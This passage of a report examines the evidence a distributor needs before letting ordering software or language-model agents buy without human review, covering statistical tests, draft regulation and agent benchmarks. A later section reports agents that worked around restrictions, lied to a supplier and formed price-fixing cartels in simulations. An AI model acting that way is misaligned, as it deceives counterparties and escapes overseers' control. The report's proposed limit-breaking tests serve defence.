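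This counterintuitive result is possible because a very long perfect record might mean that the software is good, that the cases were too easy, or that nobody could detect the failures. The calculation uses the worst case that the assessors' beliefs allow, so it does not imply that long tests usually mislead. Still, an assessor who cannot rule out the bad explanations gains little from testing more cases of the same kind.

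The distributor can do more to rule out failures by varying its test than by extending it. Planted errors show whether its staff can detect failures. It can also feed faults into a copy of its data, such as a wrong pack size for 50 products, a missing day of sales or a promotion entered twice, and see whether the software or its limits stop the resulting orders. These exercises show what happens when a fault occurs, but not how often faults occur.

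It helps to count possible causes as well as lines. If the main danger is a faulty weekly update of product data, an eight-week test of 79,000 lines tests only eight updates. Eight clean updates are still consistent with as many as 31% of updates being faulty. This is another reason to limit total spending, because the limit works even when the distributor doesn't know how often such faults occur.

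### Average cost, worst losses and drift

A system that makes few serious errors can still lose money through ordinary ones. Ending review saves the distributor $15,000 a week but requires replacement safeguards that cost $4,020 a week. If 1 line in 50,000 contains a serious error, the distributor also loses $2,400 a week to serious errors that planners would have caught. That leaves $8,580 a week, or 86 cents a line, to cover the loss of the ordinary improvements planners would have made. The distributor estimates that these improvements are worth 42 cents a line, and its live trial has to show that they are worth less than 86 cents.

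Showing that ending review pays takes a large trial because profit varies so much between lines. If the standard deviation is $30 a line, the trial needs about 115,000 lines, or nearly 12 weeks, to have an 80% chance of showing it. Cancelling a random half of planners' overrides is a faster test. It would need about 2,100 overrides, or five weeks, even if profit on the overridden lines has a standard deviation of $100.

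The distributor should not use the 95% upper bound as its expected error rate when it adds up the costs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire in later calculations. After 50,000 lines without a detected error, the bound is 1 in 10,000, and at that rate the distributor would keep review. A simple Bayesian estimate that treats all low rates as equally likely beforehand gives an average of 1 in 30,000. At that rate, ending review saves about $2,800 a week. Good information from earlier years would improve the estimate. The upper bound is still useful for estimating how much the distributor could lose if it has been unlucky. That loss is $5,220 a week, which it might well be able to bear until it notices the problem.

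If it couldn't, the distributor should set a stricter criterion. The break-even point for ending review is about 1 serious error in 17,700 lines, and the distributor would need about 88,500 lines without a detected error to rule out a higher rate. Even at 1 in 50,000, it should expect about ten serious errors a year, costing $208,000 in total.

Error rates don't show how large the worst loss could be. A test without any serious errors provides no direct evidence on whether the first serious error will cost $20,000 or $2 million. The acceptance criteria should include a maximum loss that the firm can survive, and the firm should enforce it with limits on order value and total spending. Those limits don't catch missing or very small orders, so the firm also needs an alert for them.

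Drift, meaning a change in demand, suppliers or data, can make good test results out of date. Good results from five weeks in February and March are poor evidence about Christmas. The distributor could extend the test through a busy season, or it could end review only under the conditions it has tested and keep reviewing other orders, such as those with larger discounts or from new suppliers. A longer test covers more seasons, but the software supplier is more likely to update the software before it ends, and the distributor would then have to judge whether results from the old version still apply. No test covers every later change, so the distributor also needs monitoring after it removes review.

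### The EU's draft standard for medicine manufacturing

Few regulators have written down what a firm should prove before it relies on AI. One exception is the draft *Annex 22*, which European regulators wrote with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of medicines inspectorates. It would cover trained models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity in the manufacture of medicines. A food distributor wouldn't have to follow it, but several of its rules would suit any firm that is thinking of removing human review.

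| Requirement in the draft | What it would mean for the distributor |
|---|---|
| Before testing, an expert in the process approves the acceptance criteria, which must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces | Measure the software and planners together, and let somebody who understands ordering set the targets |
| The test data, and each subgroup within them, must be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence" | Calculate sample sizes for promotions and new products as well as for all lines |
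| Developers must not use the test data to build the model | Begin the shadow run after the software is final |
| If its confidence score is very low, the firm should consider letting the model answer "undecided" | Send the order to a planner instead of guessing |
| If the firm has tested a model less because a person makes the decision, it must monitor that person's performance, and may have to review every output | Treat review as a process that also needs testing |
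| The firm must assess whether any change to the model or process requires a new test | Check every software update before relying on old results |

The draft doesn't specify an adequate level of statistical confidence, so each firm has to choose and defend its own. If the software marks 30% of orders "undecided" and passes them to planners, the test supports ending review only for the other 70%, and the saving is smaller. The firm must fix the threshold for "undecided" before the test, or it could remove the software's mistakes from the results by reclassifying them as undecided.

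The second-to-last rule in the table is the most useful for a firm that wants to avoid testing, because it lets the firm test the model less if it can show that its reviewers perform consistently. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, considers this the harder part in his Pharmaceutical Online article, because most teams have much more practice at testing software than at testing people.

Annex 22 was still a draft as of 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The 2025 consultation drew about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) first expected a final document by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

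The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses, along with any model that keeps learning during use or can give different outputs for the same input. This exclusion may not last. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* reports that many respondents opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to consider which safeguards might make such models acceptable. The agency asked experts what evidence would justify relying on those safeguards, and whether for some critical decisions no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. The exclusion remains the regulators' published position until a new text appears.

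The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been stricter about review. In an April 2026 warning letter, it told a drug manufacturer that an authorised person in the firm's quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent", according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). According to the article, it is unclear whether firms could review less as a tool proves more reliable. For now, US drug manufacturers can't assume that any test result would let them drop this check.

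### Should software be no worse than people?

The draft annex's rule that a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces sounds fair, and it is easy to explain to customers and staff. It also prevents a firm from demanding perfection of software while ignoring the mistakes that people already make. But its effect depends on which process the firm uses for comparison. The distributor has four possibilities:

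| Process | Serious errors that reach suppliers each week | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Software and planners | 0.4 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Software and hard limit | 0.2 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Software, hard limit and planners | 0.08 | 1 in 125,000 |

If the distributor adds the hard limit on the day it ends review, serious errors fall from 0.4 to 0.2 a week, and the change meets the standard. If it added the limit a year earlier, serious errors rise from 0.08 to 0.2 a week when review ends, and the change fails. The final process is the same in both cases, so the standard penalises the distributor for improving its controls early. The second case also requires five times as much evidence. With 60% detection, a test that allows no detected errors would need 125,000 lines to show a rate below 1 in 25,000 in the first case, and 625,000 lines, or more than a year, to show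 a rate below 1 in 125,000 in the second.

Firms can also make the comparison unfairly by comparing an estimate of the planners' error rate with an upper bound on the software's. Suppose that planners let through 4 serious errors in 100,000 lines, while the software makes none in 30,000. The planners' estimated rate is 1 in 25,000 and the software's upper bound is 1 in 10,000, so the software may seem two and a half times worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods in this way can produce incoherent assessments, so the firm should calculate both rates by the same method. In this example, software exactly as good as the planners would have a 30% chance of making no errors in 30,000 lines, so the test is too small to show whether the software is better or worse than the planners.

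A looser standard is reasonable when the firm bears the losses itself. The distributor would accept 0.12 more serious errors a week, costing $2,400, but save $6,780 after all other costs, leaving it $4,380 better off. Under a "no worse" standard, it would spend more on preventing those errors than they cost. This reasoning holds only if the firm counts every cost, including those that fall on stores and customers.

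When other people bear the losses, the software should perform at least as well as the planners did. A hospital shouldn't accept more shortages of a vital drug to save money on planners, and a good average isn't enough if the software serves small clinics worse than the planners did. A stricter standard is justified where one fault could affect many people at once. Ten planners who each make one mistake a month will rarely make them all on the same morning, but faulty software could make ten mistakes before anyone arrives at work. Even if the average error rate is the same, the firm should require evidence that its limits on the software would contain such a fault before it lets the software order without review.

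## Extra evidence needed for language-model agents

A language-model agent can place different orders in the same situation, so a firm needs to know how much the agent's results vary as well as how good they are on average. A fixed rule would order 1,200 cases of strawberries every time, but an agent might order 1,200, then 1,150, then 1,900.

Suppose one agent's mistakes cost a firm $1,000 every week, while another's cost $800 in 19 weeks out of 20 and $4,800 in the other. Both average $1,000 a week, but only the second can cause an unexpected loss that the firm can't cover. A firm with hundreds of products may not mind, because bad weeks for some products are largely offset by good weeks for others, unless the model behind them all misreads the same event for every product at once.

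Shadow running records part of this variation, but not the consequences of an odd order once it takes effect.

### Thirty runs of the same supply chain

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied those consequences with the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. It has four players: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next one up the chain. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two weeks to arrive after the supplier ships it. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case a player owes its customer costs $1 a week. Only the retailer sees how much the public buys, which in the standard game is 4 cases a week at first and 8 from the fifth week on.

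The researchers gave each role to a separate copy of a language model and ran the 25-week game 30 times, with the same demand and instructions each time. With GPT-5 mini in every role, total costs averaged $3,927, but the worst run cost $8,644. With Qwen-3 4B, a small model that anyone can download, the average was $1,585 and the worst run cost $2,847. A firm that budgeted for the average could therefore have paid about twice its budget with either model. The average is still useful for comparing the models, since Qwen's worst run cost less than GPT-5 mini's average run.

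The paper's best-known result is that agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with student teams. It comes from a 20-week version of the game, in which the best agent setup cost $652 and 11 student teams averaged $3,207. A few very bad teams raised that average. Compared with the median team, which spent $1,735, the saving is 62%, and the best team spent only $696. Seven of the 11 teams spent less than GPT-5 mini without safeguards, which averaged $2,142. These figures exclude a twelfth team, which spent $208,920.

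People therefore vary a great deal too. But the student results differed between teams, and a firm can train its planners or give the work to the better ones. The agents' results varied even though the model and its instructions stayed the same, so the firm can't pick the good runs in advance. The researchers cite earlier studies in which students and managers got similar results in the game, so the use of students is a smaller weakness than it seems. A bigger weakness is that the students had no ordering software, while most firms would compare an agent with a planner who already has it.

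### How small differences grow

The retailer's orders varied little between runs, while those of the distributor and factory varied the most. Long and colleagues call this growth in variation "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns swings from week to week within one run, whereas agent bullwhip concerns differences between runs in the same week. The researchers measure it with a ratio:

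Ψₖ(t) = varᵣ(qₖ,ₜ) / varᵣ(qₖ₋₁,ₜ)

Here qₖ,ₜ is the order that firm k places in week t, firm k − 1 is its customer, and varᵣ is the variance across runs. If Ψ is above 1, firm k's orders are less predictable than its customer's. Suppose in week 15 of five runs the retailer orders 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 cases, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8, 8, 8 and 12. The variances are 0.4 and 6.4, so Ψ is 16.

Variation also grew over time within each firm. A wholesaler that orders 12 cases instead of 8 will later have more stock, so its next decisions will differ too. To check whether changes in demand were responsible, the researchers repeated the test with customers buying exactly 4 cases every week. The variation in orders still grew, both up the chain and over time.

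A simplified mathematical model in the paper shows why a little randomness can matter so much. Each firm forecasts demand, calculates how much stock it needs and then makes a random error with variance σ². The variance of the kth firm's orders across runs is at least:

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

θ is the number of weeks of forecast demand that the firm wants in stock or on order, and λ is the weight that its forecast gives to the latest order it received. If θ is 3 and λ is 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The retailer's variance is then 2σ², while the factory's is at least 56σ², or 28 times as large. If the firms react more slowly to new orders, with λ at 0.05, the factory's variance is still at least six times the retailer's. Real agents don't follow this formula, and the model even allows negative orders, but it explains how errors too small to notice in a shop could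 disrupt a factory.

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the model several times and use the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, but orders still varied widely between runs. They conclude that the model lacks a stable method of ordering and makes systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring beer already on its way. Voting can make such mistakes more common. If 60% of the model's answers leave out the beer in transit, the winning answer in a vote of 100 will leave it out about 97% of the time. If the answers split evenly between two quantities, either could win, and the next week's situation will depend on which one does. Even when voting reduces σ², the supply chain still amplifies the remaining errors.

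### Spending limits and further training

A simple spending limit worked better than voting. The researchers capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, which prevented it from placing enormous orders after running out of stock. They also trained Qwen further on simulated games with random demand. After each batch, the training reinforced decisions that had led to lower costs than the same role's decisions in the other games.

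| Qwen-3 4B, 30 runs of 25 weeks | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Spending limit | About $1,240 | 12% | About $1,570 |
| Further training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

Training reduced costs the most, but the limit made results just as consistent relative to their average and needed no access to the model's internals. In the 20-week game, a limit also cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%. Limits are probably harder to set in practice than in the experiment, because the researchers knew total demand in advance and a real firm would have to estimate it. A limit that is too low would block necessary orders during a genuine surge in demand.

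The training succeeded only when all four roles shared one model. When the researchers trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the supply chain did worse than with no training. They attribute this largely to the lack of information about costs across the whole chain. But the successful version also judged each order by the later costs of the role that placed it, so sharing the model may have mattered more than sharing the cost data. Either way, a distributor can't easily repeat this training with suppliers that are separate companies.

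### Mistakes that repeat

An agent can also make the same mistake every time. Repeating a test won't reveal the mistake unless somebody knows what the right order would have been.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, looked for such biases in five models. One test used a product with a single selling period, like the strawberries, for which the best order can be calculated. People tend to order too close to average demand in this situation. The researchers measured the same tendency in the models with a factor α:

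order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

An agent with an α of 0 orders the right amount, and one with an α of 1 orders average demand. α was about 0.4 for GPT-4.1, about 1 for GPT-4o and 1.375 for DeepSeek-V3, which adjusted its orders from the average in the wrong direction. If average demand were 100 cases and the best order 140, these three models would order about 124, 100 and 85. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no bias toward average demand. Instructions to reason more deliberately reduced Qwen-2.5-72B's α from 0.7 to about 0.26, which would raise its order in this example from 112 cases to about 130.

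Doing well on that test didn't guarantee good results elsewhere. All five models amplified swings in orders in the Beer Game, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the most. Sharing information about the other firms reduced the swings, but GPT-4o then tended to copy its partners' orders. In another test, where delivery times varied, Qwen-2.5-72B held enough stock on average to cover almost seven periods of demand, but still ran out in 26% of periods.

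These are older models, but Baek and colleagues found a similar weakness in Gemini 3 Flash. They tested it on 720 cases with artificial demand patterns and 600 built from H&M's sales records. Deliveries were immediate, took four periods or were unpredictable, in which case a quarter of orders never arrived. When a shortage cost no more than a leftover, the model deciding alone had stock left in 74% of periods. When a shortage cost 19 times as much, it had stock left in 76%, although it should have ordered much more. Under the fixed rule, the share of periods with stock left rose from 47% to 60%. A firm that tells an agent how much shortages cost therefore can't assume that the agent will order accordingly.

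One solution is to have conventional algorithms calculate the order quantities. Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026) did this in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, using a language model only to collect information from a simulated manager and explain the result. Costs were 32.1% lower than when GPT-4o made the decisions itself. Giving GPT-4o perfectly accurate information didn't improve its decisions, which suggests that it was failing at the calculation.

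But formulas can perform badly when their assumptions are wrong. Baek and colleagues scored each method by its profit as a share of the most it could have earned by meeting all demand with nothing left over. With steady demand and predictable deliveries, the rule scored 0.802 and the language model alone scored 0.653. When orders could disappear, which the rule can't detect, the rule scored only 0.154, while a language model that saw the rule's recommendation but made the final decision scored 0.385. This combination also scored highest over all 1,320 cases, at 0.538, compared with 0.445 for the rule alone. A test under normal conditions could therefore favour the rule even though the agent does better when there are supply problems.

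### Final decisions and periodic guidance

The classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues suggests that people can lose most of the value they add if they stop reviewing orders and only supervise the agent. The researchers also ran the agent without a person, 100 times on each of the three products, and scored it the same way as the participants.

| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| A person, after seeing the agent's order and its reasons | 0.534 |
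| The agent, with no person | 0.482 |
| A person, after seeing only the fixed rule's order | 0.466 |
| The agent, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

The first arrangement beat both the agent alone and the agent with guidance by margins very unlikely to be due to chance. The agent with guidance did slightly worse than the agent alone, but that difference may be noise.

People helped by ordering more when the agent failed to notice that deliveries of a product had vanished, by reacting faster to jumps in demand, and by ordering fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn. Someone who gives advice every four periods may spot the same problems, but by then several orders may already have gone out, and the agent still has to turn the advice into quantities.

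A firm that replaces review with supervision should therefore test the new arrangement, including how quickly the supervisor can act. The experiment tested only written guidance. A supervisor who can cancel individual orders and gets an alert when a delivery is overdue might do much better. An automatic check for overdue deliveries could also solve part of the problem without review or supervision.

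These results are not enough to show that review is worth its cost. The distributor's two-minute check costs $1.50. The gain of 0.052 over the agent alone is worth $5.20 on an order line that could earn at most $100, but only $1.04 on one that could earn at most $20. The participants also managed one product at a time, while a planner may have hundreds of lines waiting. When the researchers compared the combination with whichever was better alone, the person or the agent, the average gain was statistically clear for only one of the three products. The experiment measured profit in a short game, so it provides little evidence about how often either arrangement would stop a rare, very expensive mistake.

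### Newer models and real businesses

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026. Each model completed five runs, and in each run the agent started with ¥100,000 and ran online shops for a simulated year. About a quarter of the suppliers were fraudulent. Customers and suppliers followed fixed rules, so differences between a model's runs came almost entirely from the agent.

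The stronger models made far more money, but some were still erratic. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with ¥1.43 million on average. GPT-5.5 had the third-highest average, ¥702,000, yet it went bankrupt in two of its five runs, both times on day 17, before it had received any sales revenue. Even five runs without a bankruptcy would be weak evidence of safety, because they are consistent with a bankruptcy rate as high as 45%.

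Models could also earn high profits while buying poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol sent 18.5% of its purchasing budget to fraudulent suppliers, compared with 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, which ended the year with less than a fifth as much money. Experience did not reliably help either. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers accounted for a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. The benchmark comes from Alibaba's Qwen team and ranks some of the team's own models. It dates from August, so newer models may do better. *RetailBench* (2026), which covers pricing, restocking and supplier selection, also found that current agents were far from stable over long periods.

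Published scores often leave out this variation. For example, the headline score of Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running a vending machine, is an average of five runs (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). A buyer should ask for all five results.

A good result with one model or prompt may also not carry over to another. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had an agent play the retailer in a Beer Game and compared nine ways of organising its reasoning. Having several copies of the model discuss the decision led to the lowest costs of the nine with DeepSeek-V3 but the highest with GPT-4.1. When Long and colleagues reworded the agents' goal, GPT-5 mini's costs rose by 22% in their detailed results, although they describe the effect on newer models as negligible.

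A few agents already run real businesses, mostly as experiments by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In April 2026 it put an agent that uses Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. The Associated Press's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that the agent ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By May the café had made $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of about $21,000, though much of the money went on one-time setup costs. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent bought too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs employee suggested that old orders no longer fit in the text the model can process at once.

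A limit on order value might not have stopped the purchase of the gloves, because they are cheap. A program that gave the agent data on current stock and outstanding orders before every decision, as in the design by Baek and colleagues, would probably have helped more. A rule that flags any order for more than a few months' use probably would have too.

Andon Labs also gave an agent that uses Anthropic's Claude $100,000 and a corporate card to run a shop in San Francisco, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). A reporter who visited in April found seemingly random stock and far too many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that in August the agent fired an employee for lateness, after somebody reminded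 it of an attendance policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reposted an account of a September visit whose headline describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

The two businesses are most useful for identifying failures to test for, especially lost records of earlier orders and policies. They don't show how an agent would manage a distributor's stock, because Andon Labs set them up to find weaknesses, new cafés and shops often lose money under human managers too, and nobody ran a comparable business alongside them.

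### Limits that the agent cannot change

In 2026 several leading AI developers disclosed that their own agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. A firm should therefore enforce spending limits and permissions outside the agent. An instruction such as "never spend more than $5,000" makes a larger order less likely, but a payment system that rejects every order above $5,000 blocks it whatever the model outputs. The limit should also cover total daily spending, or the agent could split a $20,000 order into four $5,000 orders. The agent's account shouldn't have permission to raise its own limit, approve a new supplier or edit the log that people use to check it. These controls protect the firm against misunderstandings and manipulation by outsiders, as well as deliberate workarounds.

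Spending limits don't control what an agent tells other companies. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a simulation in which Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In other simulated businesses, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. In a later simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A real company could face legal claims for the same conduct. If an agent only needs to order goods, the firm can restrict it to a standard order form. If it has to negotiate, a person needs to check what it writes.

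### Additional tests

Before a firm lets a language-model agent order without review, it should add these tests to the ones that any ordering software needs:

1. **Repeat identical decisions.** Give the agent 200 saved situations, 20 times each, and compare the quantities. The acceptance criteria should set the largest difference that the firm will tolerate.
2. **Repeat whole seasons.** Simulate several months at least 30 times, with the agent's orders taking effect, and report the worst run as well as the average. Thirty runs without a disaster still leave room for a nearly 10% chance of one, so a firm that couldn't survive a disaster needs many more runs or a limit that prevents it.
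3. **Hold demand constant.** If orders still vary between runs, the agent is causing the variation. Include suppliers in the simulation where possible, because the variation may be much larger further up the chain.
4. **Compare orders with known answers.** Use cases where a formula gives the best order, then change the cost of shortages and leftovers to see whether the agent adjusts enough.
5. **Create supply problems.** Lose a delivery, delay another, double demand without warning and add a dishonest supplier.
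6. **Run the agent for longer than its memory lasts.** Check whether it still accounts for old orders, supplier problems and its own policies after the original messages have dropped out of view.
7. **Try to break the limits.** Use the agent's own account to overspend, split an order, add a supplier and alter the log. Other systems should block every attempt, and staff should also pose as suppliers and try to talk the agent into bad purchases.
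8. **Test the people in their new role.** Compare the agent alone, the agent with the planned supervision and the agent with full review on the same cases.
9. **Repeat the tests after changes.** For an agent, these include reworded instructions and a different way of storing notes, as well as a new model.

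## Choosing which individual decisions people still see

A firm can end review for most decisions and keep it for those that a planner is likely to improve. The distributor's planners improve 180 of the 10,000 order lines they check each week. Reviewing only those 180 would cost $270 a week instead of $15,000, but the distributor doesn't know in advance which lines they are. Any method of choosing will pick some lines that need no change and skip some that a planner would have improved.

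There are four main ways to choose. A value limit sends a planner every line that costs more than a set amount. Exception rules send lines that meet a stated condition, such as a new product. A confidence score sends the lines on which the software's decision is least certain. A predictor, a model trained on planners' past decisions, sends the lines a planner would probably improve. The invented lines below show how the four differ, with a $5,000 value limit and exception rules for new products and quantities more than double the usual.

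| Order line | Value limit | Exception rules | Confidence score | Predictor | Would review help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottled water, $18,000, the same as every week | Review | Skip | Skip | Skip | No |
| Oat drink launched two weeks ago, $1,200 | Skip | Review | Review | Review | Often |
| Burgers, $3,000, for a weekend with uncertain weather | Skip | Skip | Review | Skip | No, because the planner can't predict the weather either |
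| Ice cream, $800, for a town with a festival that only the planner knows about | Skip | Skip | Skip | Review, if planners have improved similar lines | Yes |
| Rice, $2,500, a quarter too much because of a wrong pack size | Skip | Skip | Skip | Skip | Only if the planner checks the pack size |

### Value limits and exception rules

A value limit is easy to explain, but the size of an order is a poor guide to whether a planner would change it. Like a hard limit, it misses orders that are too small. If a data fault turns a $9,000 order for baby formula into a $900 one, the fault takes the order below the limit, so nobody reviews it. A limit based on profit margin would probably lead to more improvements than one based on order value, since Kesavan and colleagues found that merchants' gains came mainly from the products that earned the most.

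Exception rules let software apply what people have learned from past problems. Each rule names a condition, and any line that meets one goes to a planner. Useful rules for the distributor might cover promotions, new suppliers, overdue deliveries and products with less than eight weeks of sales. The rules can't catch problems that nobody has thought of or errors that look ordinary. For example, a rule that flags quantities more than double the usual would miss the rice.

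Rules also accumulate, because people add one after each bad order and rarely delete any. If ten rules each flag 3% of lines independently, together they flag 26%, and reviewing those lines costs the distributor about $3,900 a week. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) notes that rule-based systems for choosing which imports to inspect are also expensive to maintain, because they have to relearn patterns periodically.

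The distributor can find out which rules are worth keeping by recording how often planners improve the lines each rule flags. But this test can't show what the rules miss. Insurers have the same problem when they use expert rules to flag suspicious claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) points out that insurers learn whether a claim was fraudulent only if they investigate it. Their records therefore contain little about fraud that no rule describes.

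### Confidence scores

A confidence score can pick out uncertain lines that no rule covers, but only if lines with low scores contain more errors. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) tested a common way of scoring language models, asking the same question 20 times and counting how many answers agree. The scores were informative on school mathematics problems but nearly useless on medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. Below full agreement, accuracy varied little with the score.

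Review is useful only if the planner would do better than the software, and even an accurate score doesn't measure that. The burgers have a low score because the weather is uncertain, but a planner's guess would be no better than the software's. The ice cream has a high score because the software has no information about the festival.

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument using photographs of the eye that doctors check for damage from diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and an algorithm on about 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced errors to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from giving doctors the images on which the algorithm did badly, and the rest came from having more doctors look at each of those images with the time saved on the others. Predicting the doctors' errors as well as the algorithm's worked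 better than relying on the algorithm's uncertainty alone.

### Predicting where a planner will help

Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025), in *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, applied this idea to purchasing. They used four years of orders from a large manufacturer of materials-handling equipment, the industry that makes forklift trucks. The approach has five steps:

1. For each past recommendation, record whether the planner changed it and whether the change improved the result.
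2. Train a model to estimate the chance that a planner will improve a new recommendation.
3. Set a threshold for that chance.
4. Send recommendations below the threshold straight to the supplier, and the rest to a planner.
5. Retrain the model as planners make new decisions.

The method automated about 84% of recommendations and left planners to review the rest. Automating the same number at random would have kept about 16% of the planners' improvements. The method kept three times as many, or about 48%, so the firm still lost slightly more than half.

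In *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, a talk about a 2022 draft of the study, Imdahl (2023) reported that planners changed 3.5% of orders. Apparently about 40% of those changes helped, although the slide labels that figure only "Decision Evaluation". If so, planners improved about 1.4% of all orders, close to the distributor's 1.8%. The draft's method automated a little over 70% of orders, compared with the published method's 84%, so the talk's figures may not match the published analysis exactly. Planners changed 5.9% of the orders the draft's method left to them, and 47% of those changes were improvements. They therefore improved 2.8% of the orders they saw, twice the average. The published method did better, selecting orders that were three times as likely as average to be improved.

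If a predictor worked equally well for the distributor, planners would review 1,600 lines a week and improve 86 of them. The improvements would be worth about $5,200, while harmful changes would cost $1,000 and review $2,400, for a net gain of about $1,800 a week. Reviewing 1,600 lines at random would lose about $1,700. These figures leave out serious errors, which need separate treatment.

Random selection is easy to beat, so the distributor should also compare the predictor with simple rules. Suppose promotions and new products make up 1,000 lines a week, and planners improve 60 of them. Reviewing only those lines would gain about $1,500 a week. The predictor would then gain only $300 a week more than a rule that takes an afternoon to write, and that might not cover the cost of building and maintaining the predictor.

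A firm may not need a person to make changes that a model can predict. Imdahl describes a study by Sun and colleagues in which warehouse workers switched from the recommended box size in 5.8% of decisions, usually to a larger box. Switching slowed packing. The researchers predicted when workers would switch and had the software recommend the larger box from the start. Workers then switched much less often, which saved an estimated $2.6 million.

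### Where to set the threshold

The threshold should be the chance of improvement at which reviewing a line exactly pays for itself. Let q be the predicted chance that a planner will improve the line, p the gain from an improvement, s the average loss on a reviewed line that the planner doesn't improve, and c the cost of reviewing a line. Review is worthwhile if:

q × p − (1 − q) × s − c > 0

Collecting the terms that contain q gives q × (p + s) > s + c, so the firm should review the line if:

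q > (s + c)/(p + s)

For the distributor, p is $60 and c is $1.50. Harmful changes cost $6,600 a week, spread over the 9,820 lines that planners don't improve, so s is about $0.67. The threshold is 2.17/60.67, or about 3.6%. The average line has a 1.8% chance of improvement, so a line is worth reviewing only if its chance is at least about twice the average.

Imdahl expresses the same condition as a ratio in his talk. At the best threshold, the ratio of lines that planners don't improve to lines they do is (p − c)/(s + c). For the distributor that is 27 to 1, or one improvement in 28 lines, which is again 3.6%.

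The formula treats every improvement as equally valuable, so it can show planners the wrong lines. A line with a 2% chance of gaining $500 is worth $10 before costs, while one with a 5% chance of gaining $20 is worth $1. With a threshold of 3.6%, the planner would see only the second line. A firm with enough data should predict the size of the gain as well as its chance.

The loss s can vary too, because planners may do more harm on the lines where they are most tempted to intervene. In the talk's figures, unhelpful changes affected about 2.1% of all orders but 3.1% of those the method left to planners. If harmful changes at the distributor rose in the same proportion, the predictor's net gain would fall from $1,800 a week to about $1,200.

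As in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the threshold should rise when planners are busy. If checking one line makes another miss the suppliers' deadline, at a cost of 50 cents, c rises to $2.00 and the threshold to 4.4%. Saketos and colleagues show mathematically that the best policy sends fewer cases to experts as their queue grows. In their simulations, methods that didn't account for the queue did far worse whenever experts couldn't keep up. A fixed threshold has the same weakness because in a peak week it sends planners more lines than they have time to read properly.

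### How automation removes training data

When a line goes straight to the supplier, nobody finds out whether a planner would have improved it, so the predictor learns only from the lines sent for review. If it scores a group of products too high, planners review them, find little to improve, and the scores fall. But if it scores a group too low, planners stop seeing those products and nothing corrects the scores.

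Suppose planners could improve 6% of the lines from a new supplier. There is an 8% chance that they improve none of the first 40. If that happens, a predictor that doesn't allow for the small sample will put the chance of improvement close to zero and stop sending the supplier's lines for review, even though the true rate is well above the threshold.

Saketos and colleagues observed this failure in simulations where a system learned when to trust a language model and when to ask an expert. One version relied on its current best estimate of the model's accuracy. Across runs on one set of mathematics problems, it sent between 15% and 31% of questions to the expert. Its total penalty exceeded that of the best possible policy by 11 to 10,658 points, where a wrong answer counted as 1 point. The runs that asked the expert least did worst, because after a few lucky early answers the system stopped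 making the checks that would have exposed the model's errors.

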